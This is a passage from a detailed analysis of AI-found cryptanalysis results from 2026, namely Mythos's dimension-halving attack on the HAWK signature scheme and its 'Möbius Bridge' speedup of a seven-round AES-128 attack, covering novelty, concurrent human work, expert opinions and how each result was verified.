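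Ducas told Leiden University that a human reached results similar to the AI's later in the same week. He did not name the work, but it is almost certainly *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (2026), which Mureau and Pellet-Mary of the University of Bordeaux submitted on 30 July, two days after Anthropic's announcement. Both had helped to translate HAWK's problem into quaternions. They start from that translation and observe that the secret transformation leaves part of the quaternion system fixed. An attacker therefore already knows how it acts on that part and can discard it, which leaves three of the problem's four components. With a variant of Ducas's method, the problem also reduces to SVP in dimension 3n/4 + 1.

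The word "similar" therefore overstates how close Mureau and Pellet-Mary's attack comes to Mythos's. By the Core-SVP formula, the work for one SVP computation alone on HAWK-512 falls from 2^132 to 2^112 with their attack, and to 2^75 with Mythos's. They also tested smaller cases. On a laptop, they solved every test up to n = 64 and three out of ten at n = 128, where software errors ended the other seven runs. Mythos's program recovered full HAWK-256 keys on a large server. However, Mureau and Pellet-Mary's idea is more general. It extends to other lattices over the same rings, though without the geometry that halves the dimension for HAWK.

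| Work | First public or dated | Credited to | SVP dimension for HAWK-n | For HAWK-512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ducas's method applied directly | 2023 | people | n + 1 | 513 |
| Ling's group, Eurocrypt | 2026 | people | n, for ideal lattices (possible consequence) | 512 |
| Nelson and colleagues | 25 June 2026 | people | none: the polynomial-time claim failed | none |
| Luo | 17 July 2026 (draft) | GPT-5.6 | 3n/4 + 1 | 385 |
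| Straznickas and Weis | 28 July 2026 | Mythos | n/2 + 1 | 257 |
| Mureau and Pellet-Mary | 30 July 2026 | people | 3n/4 + 1 | 385 |

Luo's draft predates Anthropic's announcement by eleven days, but Anthropic says it had already shared its attack with HAWK's designers in June. Mythos's attack therefore came at least two weeks before Luo's draft, and it is also stronger.

### The argument that the step was small

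Green wrote that the attack "does not invent fundamentally new mathematics" and that it extends well-known tools. In his view, somebody had applied them much more thoroughly than anyone before. He found this the most concerning feature of the result, because he expects AI to be good at applying known tools thoroughly.

Green's post also quotes Claude calling the result "a little embarrassing for the field" because none of its ingredients are exotic. Claude wrote this, the harshest remark in the discussion, when Green asked it for a comment. It would be a mistake to report the remark as a cryptographer's verdict, particularly because Anthropic makes Claude.

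People closer to HAWK said much the same in milder terms. Saarinen titled his slide on the attack "I know this!" and wrote that most of the ingredients were well known to the HAWK team. Van Gent told Leiden University that, looking back, his work with Pulles had been missing only one modest step. Ducas said the last step is often easier because researchers know where they want to go, and "the harder part is finding the right direction in the first place". By that reasoning, van Gent, Pulles and others had already done the harder part when Mythos took the last step.

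All three have reasonable arguments. The attack relies on van Gent and Pulles's theorem and on Ducas's algorithm, and the second ring symmetry is textbook material. Katharina Boudgoust, Erell Gachon and Pellet-Mary had already shown at the Crypto conference in 2022 that such symmetries can lower the dimension of a lattice problem for ideal lattices. In HAWK, however, the secret basis hides how the symmetry acts, and Mythos had to get around that.

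But van Gent was judging in hindsight, and a step usually looks easier once its outcome is known. In 2025 he and Pulles judged it plausible that no other easily computed symmetries existed. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence, and strictly speaking it may still be correct, because the symmetry Mythos found takes exponential time to compute. It nevertheless sank HAWK because computing it takes less work than any earlier way of recovering the key. Their focus on easily computed symmetries may have made it harder to see.

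The people best equipped to take the step had not taken it. Van Gent and Pulles, who discovered the symmetry theorem, belong to the same research group as Ducas, who invented the reduction method. They thanked him in their paper for discussing how hard it would be in practice to find short vectors in their smaller lattice. Two of these three researchers were HAWK designers. In the year between that paper and Anthropic's disclosure to the HAWK team, Pulles advertised the question at two meetings and NIST asked for work on the underlying problem.

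A year is not very long in this field, however, and nobody has said how many people searched for a symmetry during it. Few people work on lattice isomorphism, and several of them were pursuing quaternions instead. The step was not obvious, since specialists missed it. Their missing it is weaker evidence that the step was difficult, because a few people working part-time may not have reached it.

According to Anthropic's description of the search, two copies of Mythos examined the key idea. One rejected it as infeasible, and the other made it work. If the idea had been a routine consequence of van Gent and Pulles's theorem, the first copy would probably not have rejected it. A single anecdote from the company that ran the experiment is weak evidence, but it fits the view that the step was short and easy to miss.

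Ducas's distinction between direction and completion is harder to apply than it sounds. In early 2026, the literature offered several directions: quaternions, rings with real embeddings, and symmetries. Experts pursued different ones. Ling's group worked on quaternions and later on random disguises of the public key, and neither led to a strong attack on HAWK. Mythos had van Gent and Pulles's paper to follow, but it could have followed any of the others instead. Choosing which direction to pursue was part of the achievement, even though people had already opened all of them.

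Ling's view was the furthest from Green's. He told the forum that AI had "beaten humans at cryptanalysis" and had got ahead of his group twice. Only one of those cases concerns the novelty of Mythos's attack. In the other, AI helped people find a mistake in the June paper, which is a different skill. His testimony still supports the narrower point that his group did not have this result, even though it was working on HAWK's key-recovery problem at the time and had published on it at a leading conference.

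The HAWK attack is best described as a new link between known results. Mythos found a way from the public key to a lattice that no earlier attack had used. This lattice has half as many dimensions, which changes how the computation needed for the attack grows with key size. Better execution of the existing attack would have meant running the designers' own lattice reduction more efficiently in the same 2n dimensions. Green's description of the result as a more thorough use of known tools would put it in the lowest grade of novelty, which understates what was new.

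The attack is also not a new theory. It solves one family of instances and leaves the wider subject much as it was. A new theory would explain which lattices have exploitable symmetries and why. Some of that work has begun. In August, *On Module Lattices with Galois-Symmetries* (Cramer, van Gent and colleagues, 2026) extended the 2022 result from ideal lattices to a much broader class. Its theorem covers lattices on which the symmetry acts coordinate by coordinate, so it does not by itself account for HAWK. Ducas told Leiden University that mathematics constantly needs this kind of upkeep, "classification, unification, comparison", and that AI has not yet inherited the research culture of doing it diligently.

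### What near-simultaneous discovery shows

Three attacks that lower the dimension of HAWK's key-recovery problem appeared within a week. Ducas sees the one found by humans as support for his view that the hard part was already done, and the timing does suggest that the problem was ready for such an attack.

The three may also have more in common than their methods suggest. Mureau and Pellet-Mary found it "quite striking" that all of them end with nearly the same kind of lattice, a combination of grids whose spacings differ by a factor of √2 (Luo's has one extra component). They suspect hidden similarities. When Straznickas and Weis repeat their construction with complex conjugation, the symmetry that everyone else had used, they get a lattice of 3n/2 dimensions instead of n, the same dimension as Mureau and Pellet-Mary's lattice. This match suggests that the two constructions may be the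 same, but does not prove it. If they are the same, the human attack differs from Mythos's mainly in the choice of symmetry, which accounts for a 37-bit difference for HAWK-512.

Simultaneous discovery does not show that the step was easy. The attempts had common causes, including van Gent and Pulles's theorem, the translation into quaternions and HAWK's promotion to the third round in May. When a problem becomes prominent, many good researchers work on it, and several may solve it in the same month even if it is hard. Failed attempts also mostly go unreported, so nobody knows how many people or models tried and failed. The other two attacks, by people and by GPT-5.6, reached only 3n/4 + 1, and nobody else is known to have reached Mythos's n/2 + 1 independently.

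The attempts were also not all fully independent. Mureau and Pellet-Mary submitted theirs two days after Anthropic's announcement. There is no reason to think they borrowed from Anthropic, since they call the other two attacks concurrent work and their method grows out of their own earlier papers. But a researcher who learns only that such an attack exists knows that the search is worth finishing, which is Ducas's argument about knowing where one wants to go.

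Qtonic Quantum takes the timing as a sign that the capability is spreading beyond one laboratory, since two unrelated teams using different models attacked the same scheme by different routes. That inference is reasonable, but the two models did not necessarily make similar contributions, because the people supervising them had different expertise. Luo is a specialist who had found an important symmetry of HAWK two years earlier, while Anthropic says that the person directing Mythos was not an expert in lattice cryptography.

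The cluster of results makes it likely that HAWK would have lost security that summer even without Mythos. By the Core-SVP formula, Mureau and Pellet-Mary's attack lowers HAWK-512's security by about 20 bits, and the scheme had only 7 bits to spare above its target. It is uncertain whether the designers would have withdrawn HAWK over this smaller loss, but they would still have had to double its parameters to make up for it.

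## The AES result: a large speedup of an impractical attack

At least four other groups came close to Mythos's result on HAWK in 2026, but no one seems to have been near its result on AES. Mythos improved an attack that no one had improved since 2013. Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen proposed the cipher in 1998, and any progress on a cipher that old is unusual. How much progress Mythos made depends on the measure, because only one of the attack's three resource requirements fell substantially, and it was not the largest.

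### Why cryptanalysts attack seven rounds

The best known attack on all ten rounds of AES-128, which Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published in 2011, takes only about four times less computation than trying every key. The 2013 attack on seven rounds by Derbez, Fouque and Jean takes about half a billion times less. With an advantage that large, researchers can compare methods and see how quickly the advantage disappears as they add rounds. Anthropic adds that a technique that works on fewer rounds may later generalise to the full cipher.

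Attacks on fewer rounds also guide cipher design, because designers find out how many rounds they can attack and then add a safety margin. Cryptographers have disagreed about whether the margin in AES is wide enough. After new attacks on AES-256 appeared in 2009, Bruce Schneier urged NIST to raise AES-128 from ten rounds to 16, according to eWeek's *Latest AES Encryption Attack Not the End of the World*, but NIST kept ten. Schneier was calmer about AI cryptanalysis in Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), which mentions the HAWK and AES results: "Still early results, but this is definitely something to watch."

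Seven rounds is also about the most that this family of attacks can break in AES-128. The attacker's precomputed table describes four rounds in the middle of the cipher, and the attacker guesses enough of the key to undo one round before them and two after. Undoing one more round would involve all 16 bytes of that round's key, and guessing those is as much work as guessing an entire AES-128 key. AES-192 and AES-256 have longer keys, so an attacker can guess more key bytes and still do less work than trying every key. By 2014, researchers had reached nine of the 12 rounds of AES-192 and nine of the 14 rounds of AES-256, and by 2016 they had reached ten rounds of AES-256.

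### The human attacks, 2008 to 2013

Hüseyin Demirci and Ali Aydın Selçuk began this line of attacks in 2008. They took 256 inputs that differ only in one byte, which takes every possible value, and listed one byte of each result after four rounds. There are 2^2048 possible lists of 256 bytes, but Demirci and Selçuk showed that 25 bytes of internal data determine the list, so at most 2^200 can occur. These lists form the precomputed table of the meet-in-the-middle attack. The table has far more entries than AES-128 has keys, so the method was faster than trying every key only for AES-256.

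Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir extended it to AES-128 in 2010 with two ideas. First, one of the unknown key bytes only changes the order of the 256 values. If the attacker records how often each value occurs and ignores the order, they don't have to guess that byte, which leaves 256 times fewer guesses. Second, they restricted the attack to pairs of inputs whose differences follow a rare pattern through the middle rounds, which cut the table to 2^127 entries. After they traded memory against data and time, the attack needed 2^116 of each, which made it faster than trying every key.

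In 2013 Derbez, Fouque and Jean found that the same rare pattern reveals more than the 2010 attack had used. It reduces the number of bytes needed to determine an entry in the table from 24 to 10. For each pair of inputs, it also limits eight of the nine key bytes that the attacker still has to guess to about 65,000 plausible combinations, instead of 2^64. It doesn't restrict the ninth byte, so the attacker has to try all 256 of its values every time.

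One version of their attack has the victim encrypt 2^113 inputs, after which the matching takes only 2^75 time. Because the data requirement was the larger of the two, they accepted a looser pattern, which cut the data to 2^105 inputs but raised the time to 2^99. Mythos then reduced that time.

| Year | Work | Years since previous step | Data | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Demirci and Selçuk | first in the line | no gain on AES-128 | no gain on AES-128 | no gain on AES-128 |
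| 2010 | Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir | 2 | 2^116 | 2^116 | 2^116 |
| 2013 | Derbez, Fouque and Jean | 3 | 2^105 | 2^99 | 2^90 |
| 2026 | Nasr and Carlini, from Mythos's work | 13 | 2^105 | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 | about 2^90 |

The 13-year gap alone does not prove that the last step was hard. Specialists kept working on reduced-round AES throughout, but mostly with other aims. In 2013 Derbez and Fouque wrote a program that searched this family of attacks automatically and reached more rounds of AES-192 and AES-256. In 2020 Achiya Bar-On, Dunkelman, Keller, Eyal Ronen and Shamir published attacks on reduced-round AES that need only practical amounts of data and memory. According to Nasr and Carlini, neither group improved on 2^99 time with 2^105 chosen plaintexts. Neither had much reason to try, since the victim already had to perform more encryptions (2^105) than the attacker (2^99).

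### The Möbius Bridge

The unrestricted ninth byte lies near the output end of the cipher. Ignoring the order of the values does not help with this byte, because the byte changes the values themselves. To get back to the point where the table applies, the attacker has to combine each value with the unknown byte and then undo an S-box. If the S-box were random, the 256 possibilities for the byte would give 256 unrelated lists, and the attacker would have to look up each one.

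But AES's designers built its S-box from a short formula rather than at random. The formula inverts each byte in a finite field, a number system with 256 elements where you can add, multiply and divide, and then applies a fixed affine transformation. They chose it for its provable resistance to differential cryptanalysis, which tracks how differences between inputs spread through a cipher. A short formula also reassures users that nobody hid a weakness in the S-box.

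Mythos exploited the formula, which relates all the lists that the unknown byte can produce to one another in a simple way. Frank Denis's *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) explains that the relation is a Möbius transformation, a function that divides one linear expression by another. After a change of form, it becomes a scaling followed by a shift. Mythos devised a fingerprint of the list that stays the same under all 65,280 possible combinations of scaling and shift, much as a triangle's angles stay the same whatever its size and position. The attacker computes one fingerprint and looks it up, instead of trying 256 values of the key byte. The byte is still part of the key, as Denis points out, and the attacker recovers it later.

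The same idea cannot remove a second byte, so applying it again to this attack will not give another factor of 256. Only one S-box separates the ninth byte from the point where the attacker makes the comparison. According to Nasr and Carlini, every other unknown byte also passes through at least one step that mixes bytes in groups of four, which destroys the simple relation.

### How much faster the attack is

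Without the guess, the attacker must test 2^88 candidates instead of 2^96. This 256-fold reduction is the same however time is measured, but the time needed to test each candidate depends on the measure, because the fingerprint takes longer to compute than the older attack's simple count of values. With the most direct method of computing it, the whole attack would take 2^99.7 time, which is slower than the 2013 attack.

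Nasr and Carlini therefore describe a faster way to compute the fingerprint, which cuts the time to 2^91.4, about 190 times less than in 2013. Savings in how the attacker organises the work cut it further to 2^89.3, about 830 times less than in 2013.

The smaller speedup, which gives a time of 2^91.4 rather than 2^89.3, is the safer one to quote. Specialists measure time by counting table lookups and treating 160 lookups as one AES encryption. Nasr and Carlini say this convention is least precise for the kinds of operation that account for the difference between the two figures, and they suggest 2^91.4 to readers who distrust the more detailed count.

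Some of the additional savings would also speed up the 2013 attack. Nasr and Carlini compared their attack with the published 2013 version and with one with the same improvements. They also timed the main steps of each attack on a real processor and multiplied the results by the number of times each step would run.

| Compared with | Speedup by counting lookups | Speedup from timed steps |
|---|---|---|
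| The 2013 attack as published | about 840 times | about 360 times |
| The 2013 attack with the same improvements | 256 times | about 115 times |

All the figures show a large speedup, but the second row is the better measure of the Möbius Bridge because the attacks it compares differ mainly in that idea. Nasr and Carlini explain that the timed speedups are smaller partly because their test program leaves out one of the savings that the count includes.

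Slashdot's *Anthropic AI Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms* quotes a New York Times report that Anthropic had made the attack 200 to 1,000 times faster. None of the comparisons above supports that range, and Anthropic's post gives 800 as the upper limit.

The choice of unit also affects the comparison with trying every key. Modern processors have special instructions that run AES about 35 times faster than ordinary software, and someone trying every key could use them for the entire search. Measured in encryptions at that speed, the new attack takes 2^95.5 units of time instead of 2^89.3, which is still more than 2^30 times faster than trying every key.

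### What the data requirement does to the gain

Suppose the attacker and the victim can each carry out a trillion encryptions per second. The 2013 attack would take the attacker about 20 billion years, and the new one between 24 million and 100 million years. For either attack, the victim would need about 1.3 trillion years to encrypt the chosen plaintexts. The victim's work has therefore gone from 64 times the attacker's to between 12,000 and 53,000 times, because the new attack reduces only the attacker's work.

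Cryptographers often summarize an attack by its largest resource requirement. That figure is 2^105 for both attacks, and Nasr and Carlini say that the overall complexity of theirs "has not improved".

Nasr and Carlini also give a second version of the attack, which balances data, time and memory. It needs 2^96.1 data, 2^96.3 time and 2^96.1 memory. The balanced attack that Derbez, Fouque and Jean gave in 2013 needed 2^97 data, 2^99 time and 2^98 memory. The largest of the three requirements therefore falls from 2^99 to 2^96.3, a factor of about 6.5. This figure assumes that fingerprints from wrong guesses match the table only as often as random ones would. Using a longer fingerprint removes the need for that assumption but raises the largest requirement to 2^96.9, which is still about four times better than in 2013.

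The balanced version needs less data because it uses 480 tables, which give each pair of inputs many chances to match. The additional tables alone would not have helped, since with the 2013 type of table entry the attack would have a complexity of 2^99.2, slightly more than the older attack. The gain comes from the Möbius Bridge, which makes each entry much faster to compute. To get this gain, the attacker again guesses nine key bytes, because guessing a different byte near the input lets them compute the fingerprint from only 16 of the values in each list instead of 255.

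Between 2010 and 2013, the largest resource requirement in this line of attacks fell from 2^116 to 2^99, a factor of about 130,000. The new balanced attack of 2026 lowers it by a further factor of between four and seven. Seven-round AES-128 is still far out of reach, since a victim encrypting a trillion blocks per second would need about 2.7 billion years to supply the data for that attack.

"200 to 800 times faster" fairly describes the main attack if followed by "for the same amount of data". Specialists count an attack as an improvement if it lowers one requirement without raising the others, as the main attack does. The factor of six better measures how much closer anyone has come to breaking seven rounds. Even that is somewhat generous, because it depends on counting one chosen plaintext as equivalent to one encryption on the attacker's own machine, when it is easier for an attacker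 to buy more machines than to make a victim encrypt more data.

### How cryptographers judged it

On Cryptography Engineering, Green called the AES result "much, much less interesting" than the HAWK result. He described it as a modest constant-factor improvement and doubted that the speedup was entirely real. Still, he found the techniques interesting and considered the result genuine progress.

His phrase "constant-factor" separates the two results less cleanly than it seems to. HAWK comes in several sizes, so cryptographers can ask whether an attack's advantage grows with the key, and the advantage of Mythos's attack does. Seven-round AES-128 has only one size, so every improvement to an attack on it is a constant factor, including the large one of 2013. The two results differ more clearly in magnitude. HAWK-512, a size meant for use, lost at least 42 bits of security and fell below its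 target. For seven-round AES-128, which nobody uses, one of the attack's resource requirements fell by 7.6 to 9.7 bits, and the largest fell by at most 2.7 bits.

Frank Denis, who wrote the widely used cryptographic library libsodium, reached a similar verdict. He calls the work "a clever incremental result" and says the attack's largest requirement is still data. He describes the shortcut as "the cool part" but says the speedup has no practical impact.

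Jean-Philippe Aumasson, a co-designer of the BLAKE3 hash function, gave the most favourable of these assessments. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) argues that new results on AES are so rare that this one is noteworthy however it was found. He adds that Mythos's failure to find a stronger attack, let alone one on the full cipher, may matter more. That failure is only slightly reassuring. Anthropic's account describes runs against five, six and seven rounds and none against all ten, so it is unclear how hard Mythos looked for an attack on the full cipher. About a week of failed searching by one model also adds little to almost three decades of failed attempts by people.

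Jon Callas, a co-designer of the Threefish cipher, was the least impressed. In a post to a cryptography mailing list, *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, Callas (2026) accepts that the result is real but calls it "not a big deal" and says that a human could not have published it. He also recalls an older attack that brings full AES-256 down to about 2^100, and doubts that the new one is as good.

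The comparison with AES-256 is not valid. Callas was writing from memory and almost certainly meant one of the 2009 attacks that had worried Schneier. Those are related-key attacks, which assume that the attacker sees data encrypted under several keys and knows how the keys differ. A well-designed system does not produce such keys. Nasr and Carlini's attack assumes a single unknown key, which is the usual situation and much harder for the attacker.

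Callas is probably also wrong that a human could not have published the result. The attacks of 2010 and 2013 were just as impractical, yet they appeared at Asiacrypt and Eurocrypt, two of the field's leading conferences. In 2020 the *Journal of Cryptology* published work by Bar-On and colleagues on reduced-round AES. Reviewers might have asked why a faster attack matters when it needs so much more data, but the balanced version answers that objection. A paper with a new idea and the first improvement to a well-known attack in 13 years would have had a reasonable chance of being accepted.

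Anthropic describes the two attacks as both "substantial research advances" and "expected results". Both descriptions fit the AES attack. People had been improving attacks on seven rounds for years, so another improvement was no great surprise, but this one reduced computing time substantially.

### Whether it is more novel than the HAWK attack

The HAWK attack is clearly the more consequential result because it took a scheme out of a standards competition within a day. The AES attack does not require anyone to change anything, and because it does not reach an eighth round, it gives NIST no new reason to add rounds.

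It is less clear how novel the result is. The Möbius Bridge, like the HAWK attack, is a new link between known results. The S-box formula has been public since 1998, and the idea of a fingerprint that ignores one key byte dates from 2010. The reduction in time from 2^91.4 to 2^89.3 comes mostly from better execution.

The AES attack nonetheless has a better claim to originality than the HAWK attack. Van Gent and Pulles had already told other researchers what to look for on HAWK, but no one appears to have published similar guidance for AES. Earlier attacks in this line used the S-box's table of differences but did not use the S-box's formula to remove a guess. Two weaker attacks of the same kind on HAWK also appeared within weeks, while nobody else is known to have found the Möbius Bridge.

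There are two reasons to keep that claim modest. First, the 2010 attack removed a guess at the input end of the cipher, so a cryptanalyst would naturally wonder whether the same could be done at the output end. Nasr and Carlini themselves describe their idea as the output-side counterpart of the older one. Second, few people had a strong motive to look. Specialists may have missed the idea because it was hard to see, or because reducing the attack's time seemed of little value while the data requirement stayed at 2^105. HAWK's specialists had a much stronger reason to search for the missing symmetry, so their failure is stronger evidence that it was hard to find.

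The cryptographers who developed the earlier attacks are best placed to settle the matter. Nasr and Carlini thank Dunkelman, Keller, Shamir, Derbez, Jean and Ronen for comments on an early draft. The six include everyone behind the 2010 attack and two of the three people behind the 2013 one. None of them appears to have commented in public, and Nasr and Carlini do not say in the acknowledgement whether the six thought the idea was new, surprising or even correct. The published verdicts therefore come from cryptographers who know the field well but did not develop the earlier attacks.

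## Verification: what has been checked and by whom

People who argue over how important or new the two attacks are assume that both work. That the HAWK attack works is about as certain as anything in cryptanalysis. The AES attack probably works too, but the evidence is weaker because nobody can run it.

### Four kinds of support

The most convincing support for an attack is a program that recovers a key, because a sceptic can test it without understanding the method. The sceptic generates a key pair, gives the program only the public key and checks whether it finds a working secret key. Only people who have the program can run this test. Anthropic also announced an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, and says it is much more confident in this attack because it runs from start to finish in under an hour on a desktop computer. But the company had not yet released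 the details, so outsiders had to trust its claim.

A mathematical proof can cover sizes too large to run, but the reliability of a proof on paper depends on the people who read it. Saarinen notes that the full versions of some 2026 conference papers are 80 pages long, including 50 pages of proofs that the reviewers did not have to read.

A computer can check a proof written in a formal language. The best known is Lean, a programming language whose carefully written logical core accepts a proof only if every step follows. Lean is not AI, and it checks a model's proof the same way it checks a person's.

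Some attacks are too large to run and rely on assumptions that nobody can prove. For these, cryptanalysts estimate the resources needed and test the parts they can. The 2010 and 2013 attacks on seven-round AES also rest on estimates, and nobody has run either.

For HAWK, Anthropic has a working program and a proof that experts have read. For AES, it has an estimate backed by partial tests, and a computer-checked proof about one component.

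### HAWK: a program and a proof

The released program runs from a single command and tests each recovered key with the HAWK designers' software. Straznickas and Weis also used that software to generate the HAWK-256 keys they attacked, so these were ordinary keys. For the smaller test versions they wrote their own key generator, which makes those runs slightly weaker evidence.

The program and the proof support different claims, because the program takes heuristic shortcuts that the proof does not. To connect the two, Straznickas and Weis wrote a script that checks the main steps of the proof exactly on random keys with n up to 32. One check lists every shortest vector of the new lattice and confirms that there are n + 2, matching the proof. The gate counts for HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 have less support than either the program or the proof, because each multiplies a proven number of computations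 by a modelled number of gates per computation.

The best evidence that the proof is right is that HAWK's designers accepted it. They reviewed the attack before publication and had a stronger motive than anyone to find a mistake, yet they confirmed its main claim when they withdrew the scheme.

Apon's confirmation came sooner and from someone less connected to the work. Qtonic Quantum, citing the pqc-forum thread, says he replied within about five hours of Weis's post that the result had checked out independently. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* says only "within hours". Neither account explains what he checked. Five hours is enough to follow the main argument, or to run the program on a large server, but probably not to go through every appendix.

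*From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* reports a search that had found no public third-party reproduction of the full key recovery as of 8 August 2026. This gap is small because a reproduction takes under four hours on a 96-core server, so if nobody published one, the most likely reason is that few people doubted the result. Mureau and Pellet-Mary's weaker attack also leads to a closely related lattice by a different route, which makes a basic error in Anthropic's construction less plausible.

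### AES: testing an attack that nobody can run

The full AES attack is far too large to run, so Nasr and Carlini tested its parts separately. The attack is correct if the right key guess always produces a match in the precomputed table, wrong guesses rarely do, and the stages work together.

Nasr and Carlini prove the claim about right guesses algebraically, by showing that the fingerprint stays the same when the unknown key byte changes. They consider this part fairly easy to audit.

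Wrong guesses are harder to check, because no proof covers how they behave inside AES. In one experiment, Nasr and Carlini fixed a random AES-128 key and tried all 2^32 values of four of the eight key bytes that the attacker still has to guess. Only the correct value matched the full 13-byte fingerprint. No wrong guess matched more than five bytes, and the partial matches followed the pattern expected by chance. They tested only one key, kept the other four bytes correct, and compared each guess with one table entry, whereas the real table has about 2^89 entries.

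They also computed fingerprints for three billion random lists and counted how often two matched. If the bytes of a fingerprint depended on each other, the fingerprint would distinguish fewer lists than its length suggests, and the attacker would get too many false matches. The test found a flaw in an earlier version of the fingerprint. In one of that version's two variants, the first six bytes almost completely determined the seventh, which left about 85 bits of useful information when the attack needed about 91. The final attack uses a different fingerprint, which showed no such flaw.

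The flaw shows that the tests could catch errors in Mythos's work, but three billion samples are only enough to measure the first six or seven bytes of the final fingerprint. Nasr and Carlini extrapolate to the other bytes, and in the earlier version the worst problem appeared only at the seventh byte.

Two larger experiments tested whether the stages work together. One ran the complete attack on a toy version of AES with a 24-bit key. The other used real seven-round AES-128 with planted keys, which the experimenters chose and knew, and skipped the two stages that are impractical to run. The table compares both experiments with the real attack.

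| | Toy cipher | AES-128 with planted keys | Real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key length | 24 bits | 128 bits | 128 bits |
| Precomputed table | complete, about 2^36 entries | the one correct entry and 2^24 decoys | about 2^89 entries |
| Lookups per key | 8 to 24 million | 33,282 | about 2^88 |
| How the attacker finds a useful pair of inputs | by searching the data | by using the known key | by searching 2^105 encryptions |
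| Keys recovered | 8 of 8 | 50 of 50 | never run |

Building the table for the toy attack took 77 minutes on 32 processor cores, and the attack then took between 45 seconds and about two minutes per key. It made 1/64 as many lookups as the 2013 method would have needed, which is the expected saving for a cipher with six-bit cells. The test showed that every stage works in sequence, but not that the attack is worthwhile, since trying all 2^24 keys would be much quicker than building the table.

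The planted-key experiment covers the real S-box, the real key schedule and the recovery of all 128 key bits, which the toy cipher leaves out. It succeeded 50 times out of 50, but the experimenters supplied a useful pair every time. The full attack would succeed only about 63% of the time, because its chosen plaintexts contain one such pair on average and sometimes contain none. The experimenters also saw no false matches in 1.66 million lookups, but with so few decoys they would not have expected any, even if the fingerprint were considerably worse than they believe.

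Both experiments could miss an error that appeared only at full size and only in building the table or searching for the pair. Nasr and Carlini took the method for finding the pair unchanged from the 2013 attack, so a mistake in that method would affect both attacks. The table is newer because its entries are the new fingerprints.

The tests are less independent than a reader might assume from how many there are, because Nasr and Carlini designed the calculations and then asked a language model to carry them out. A model also produced the attack and the arguments for its correctness. But Nasr and Carlini published the code, and an outsider with a well-equipped server could repeat the toy experiment in an afternoon.

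### Green's doubt about the speedup

Green wrote that it was unclear how "real" the AES speedup was. He reasoned that an analysis on paper might not yield an actual improvement once somebody worked out all the details. His post does not discuss the timing experiments.

Those experiments answer much of his doubt. Nasr and Carlini found that testing one key candidate in the new attack took 649 processor cycles. The usual method counts that test as 395 table lookups, or about 1.6 cycles per lookup, which makes the attack look slightly faster than it is. Correcting for this would raise the attack's total by about 0.7 bits. The timed speedups were smaller than the counted ones but still over a hundredfold.

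No timing can include real lookups in the full table, which would occupy about 2^94 bytes, far more than any existing storage can hold. Including them could change the measured speedup, because fetching data from a huge table is much slower than arithmetic. However, the new attack makes 256 times fewer lookups than the 2013 attack, so if lookups dominated the running time, the speedup would move towards a factor of 256.

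The attack's advantage over its predecessor remains large under different ways of measuring time, so only an error in the attack itself would eliminate it. Green is right, though, that nobody will ever see the full attack run faster.

### What the Lean proof covers

Green also warned that a computer-checked proof is very sensitive to how the theorem is formulated, and that an expert often has to check the formulation. The AES paper prints its Lean theorem in full, so an expert can check how it is formulated.

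The theorem states that if 255 values are drawn uniformly at random from a field with 256 elements, the probability that their complete fingerprint matches one of a given set of stored fingerprints is at most the size of the set divided by 2^200. With 2^89 stored fingerprints and 2^88 lookups, the expected number of false matches in the entire attack is therefore at most 2^−23, or about one in eight million.

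The real attack would produce roughly 2^76 false matches because it stores only the first 13 bytes of each fingerprint to save memory. The checked theorem doesn't cover shortened fingerprints, so someone who read only that theorem might believe that false matches almost never happen. They do no harm to the attack, because a later check discards them with much less work than the main search takes.

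The theorem also assumes, without proof, that a wrong key guess produces uniformly random values. The attacks of 2010 and 2013 relied on the same assumption, and the evidence for it here is the experiment with 2^32 guesses. "We cannot directly prove the property that we actually need," Nasr and Carlini write. They claim only that the proof rules out a hidden structural flaw in the complete fingerprint.

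Lean can confirm that the proof is valid, but the theorem it proves does not involve a key, a round or the S-box. In *An improved attack on 7-round AES*, Denis writes that a Lean theorem checks the core relation behind the Möbius Bridge, but the theorem in the paper is about false matches among random lists. Denis writes cryptographic software for a living and was being careful about the limits of the tests, so a reviewer with less time could easily make the same mistake.

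Definitions create a similar risk. Saarinen shows a Lean theorem from OpenAI about the difficulty of a lattice problem. The statement is three lines long, but it relies on a definition of NP-hardness elsewhere in the code. If that definition were wrong, Lean would still accept the proof, but the theorem would not mean what readers thought.

A Lean proof of the HAWK reduction could verify the most important step, from a public key to SVP in dimension n/2 + 1. But it could not confirm that breaking HAWK-512 takes at most 2^108 gates, because that figure depends on a model of how many gates each SVP computation takes.

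### Outside review since July

On 30 July Denis described the AES paper as a technical report without peer review and wrote that broad independent review "has only just begun". The paper appeared after the six specialists had commented on the draft, which is mildly reassuring because they are the people most likely to spot an error. Anthropic says it consulted academics to confirm its findings but does not give their conclusions.

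Straznickas and Weis submitted the HAWK paper on 3 August to the Cryptology ePrint Archive, where most cryptographers post new work. The archive approved it three days later and lists it as a preprint. Its editors screen submissions but do not referee them, so approval is weak evidence that the mathematics is right. The record lists no later revision. Anthropic's post carries one correction, to an academic's affiliation, but the mismatched HAWK-256 figures remain.

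Other specialists were working on related AES mathematics. The day after Anthropic's announcement, Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) submitted *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* to the archive. The cross-ratio is the standard quantity that a Möbius transformation leaves unchanged, so the two papers probably use similar algebra. The date suggests that Bao and colleagues started before they could have read Anthropic's paper. If so, the Möbius Bridge is a little less isolated from other research than it first appeared, and some people outside Anthropic were already well prepared to judge it.

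Outsiders can check the mathematics more easily than the account of how Mythos found it. Anthropic's *Mythos Preview’s Chain of Thought in Discovering the AES Möbius Bridge* is a version of the original transcript that Mythos rewrote for clarity. It may be faithful, but readers cannot compare it with the original.

### How long the checking took

Anthropic says that finding, developing and verifying the HAWK attack took about 60 hours in total. Mythos found the AES attack in about a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident in it. Nasr and Carlini estimate that the core idea took tens of hours of model time and that validation took hundreds of hours of their own time.

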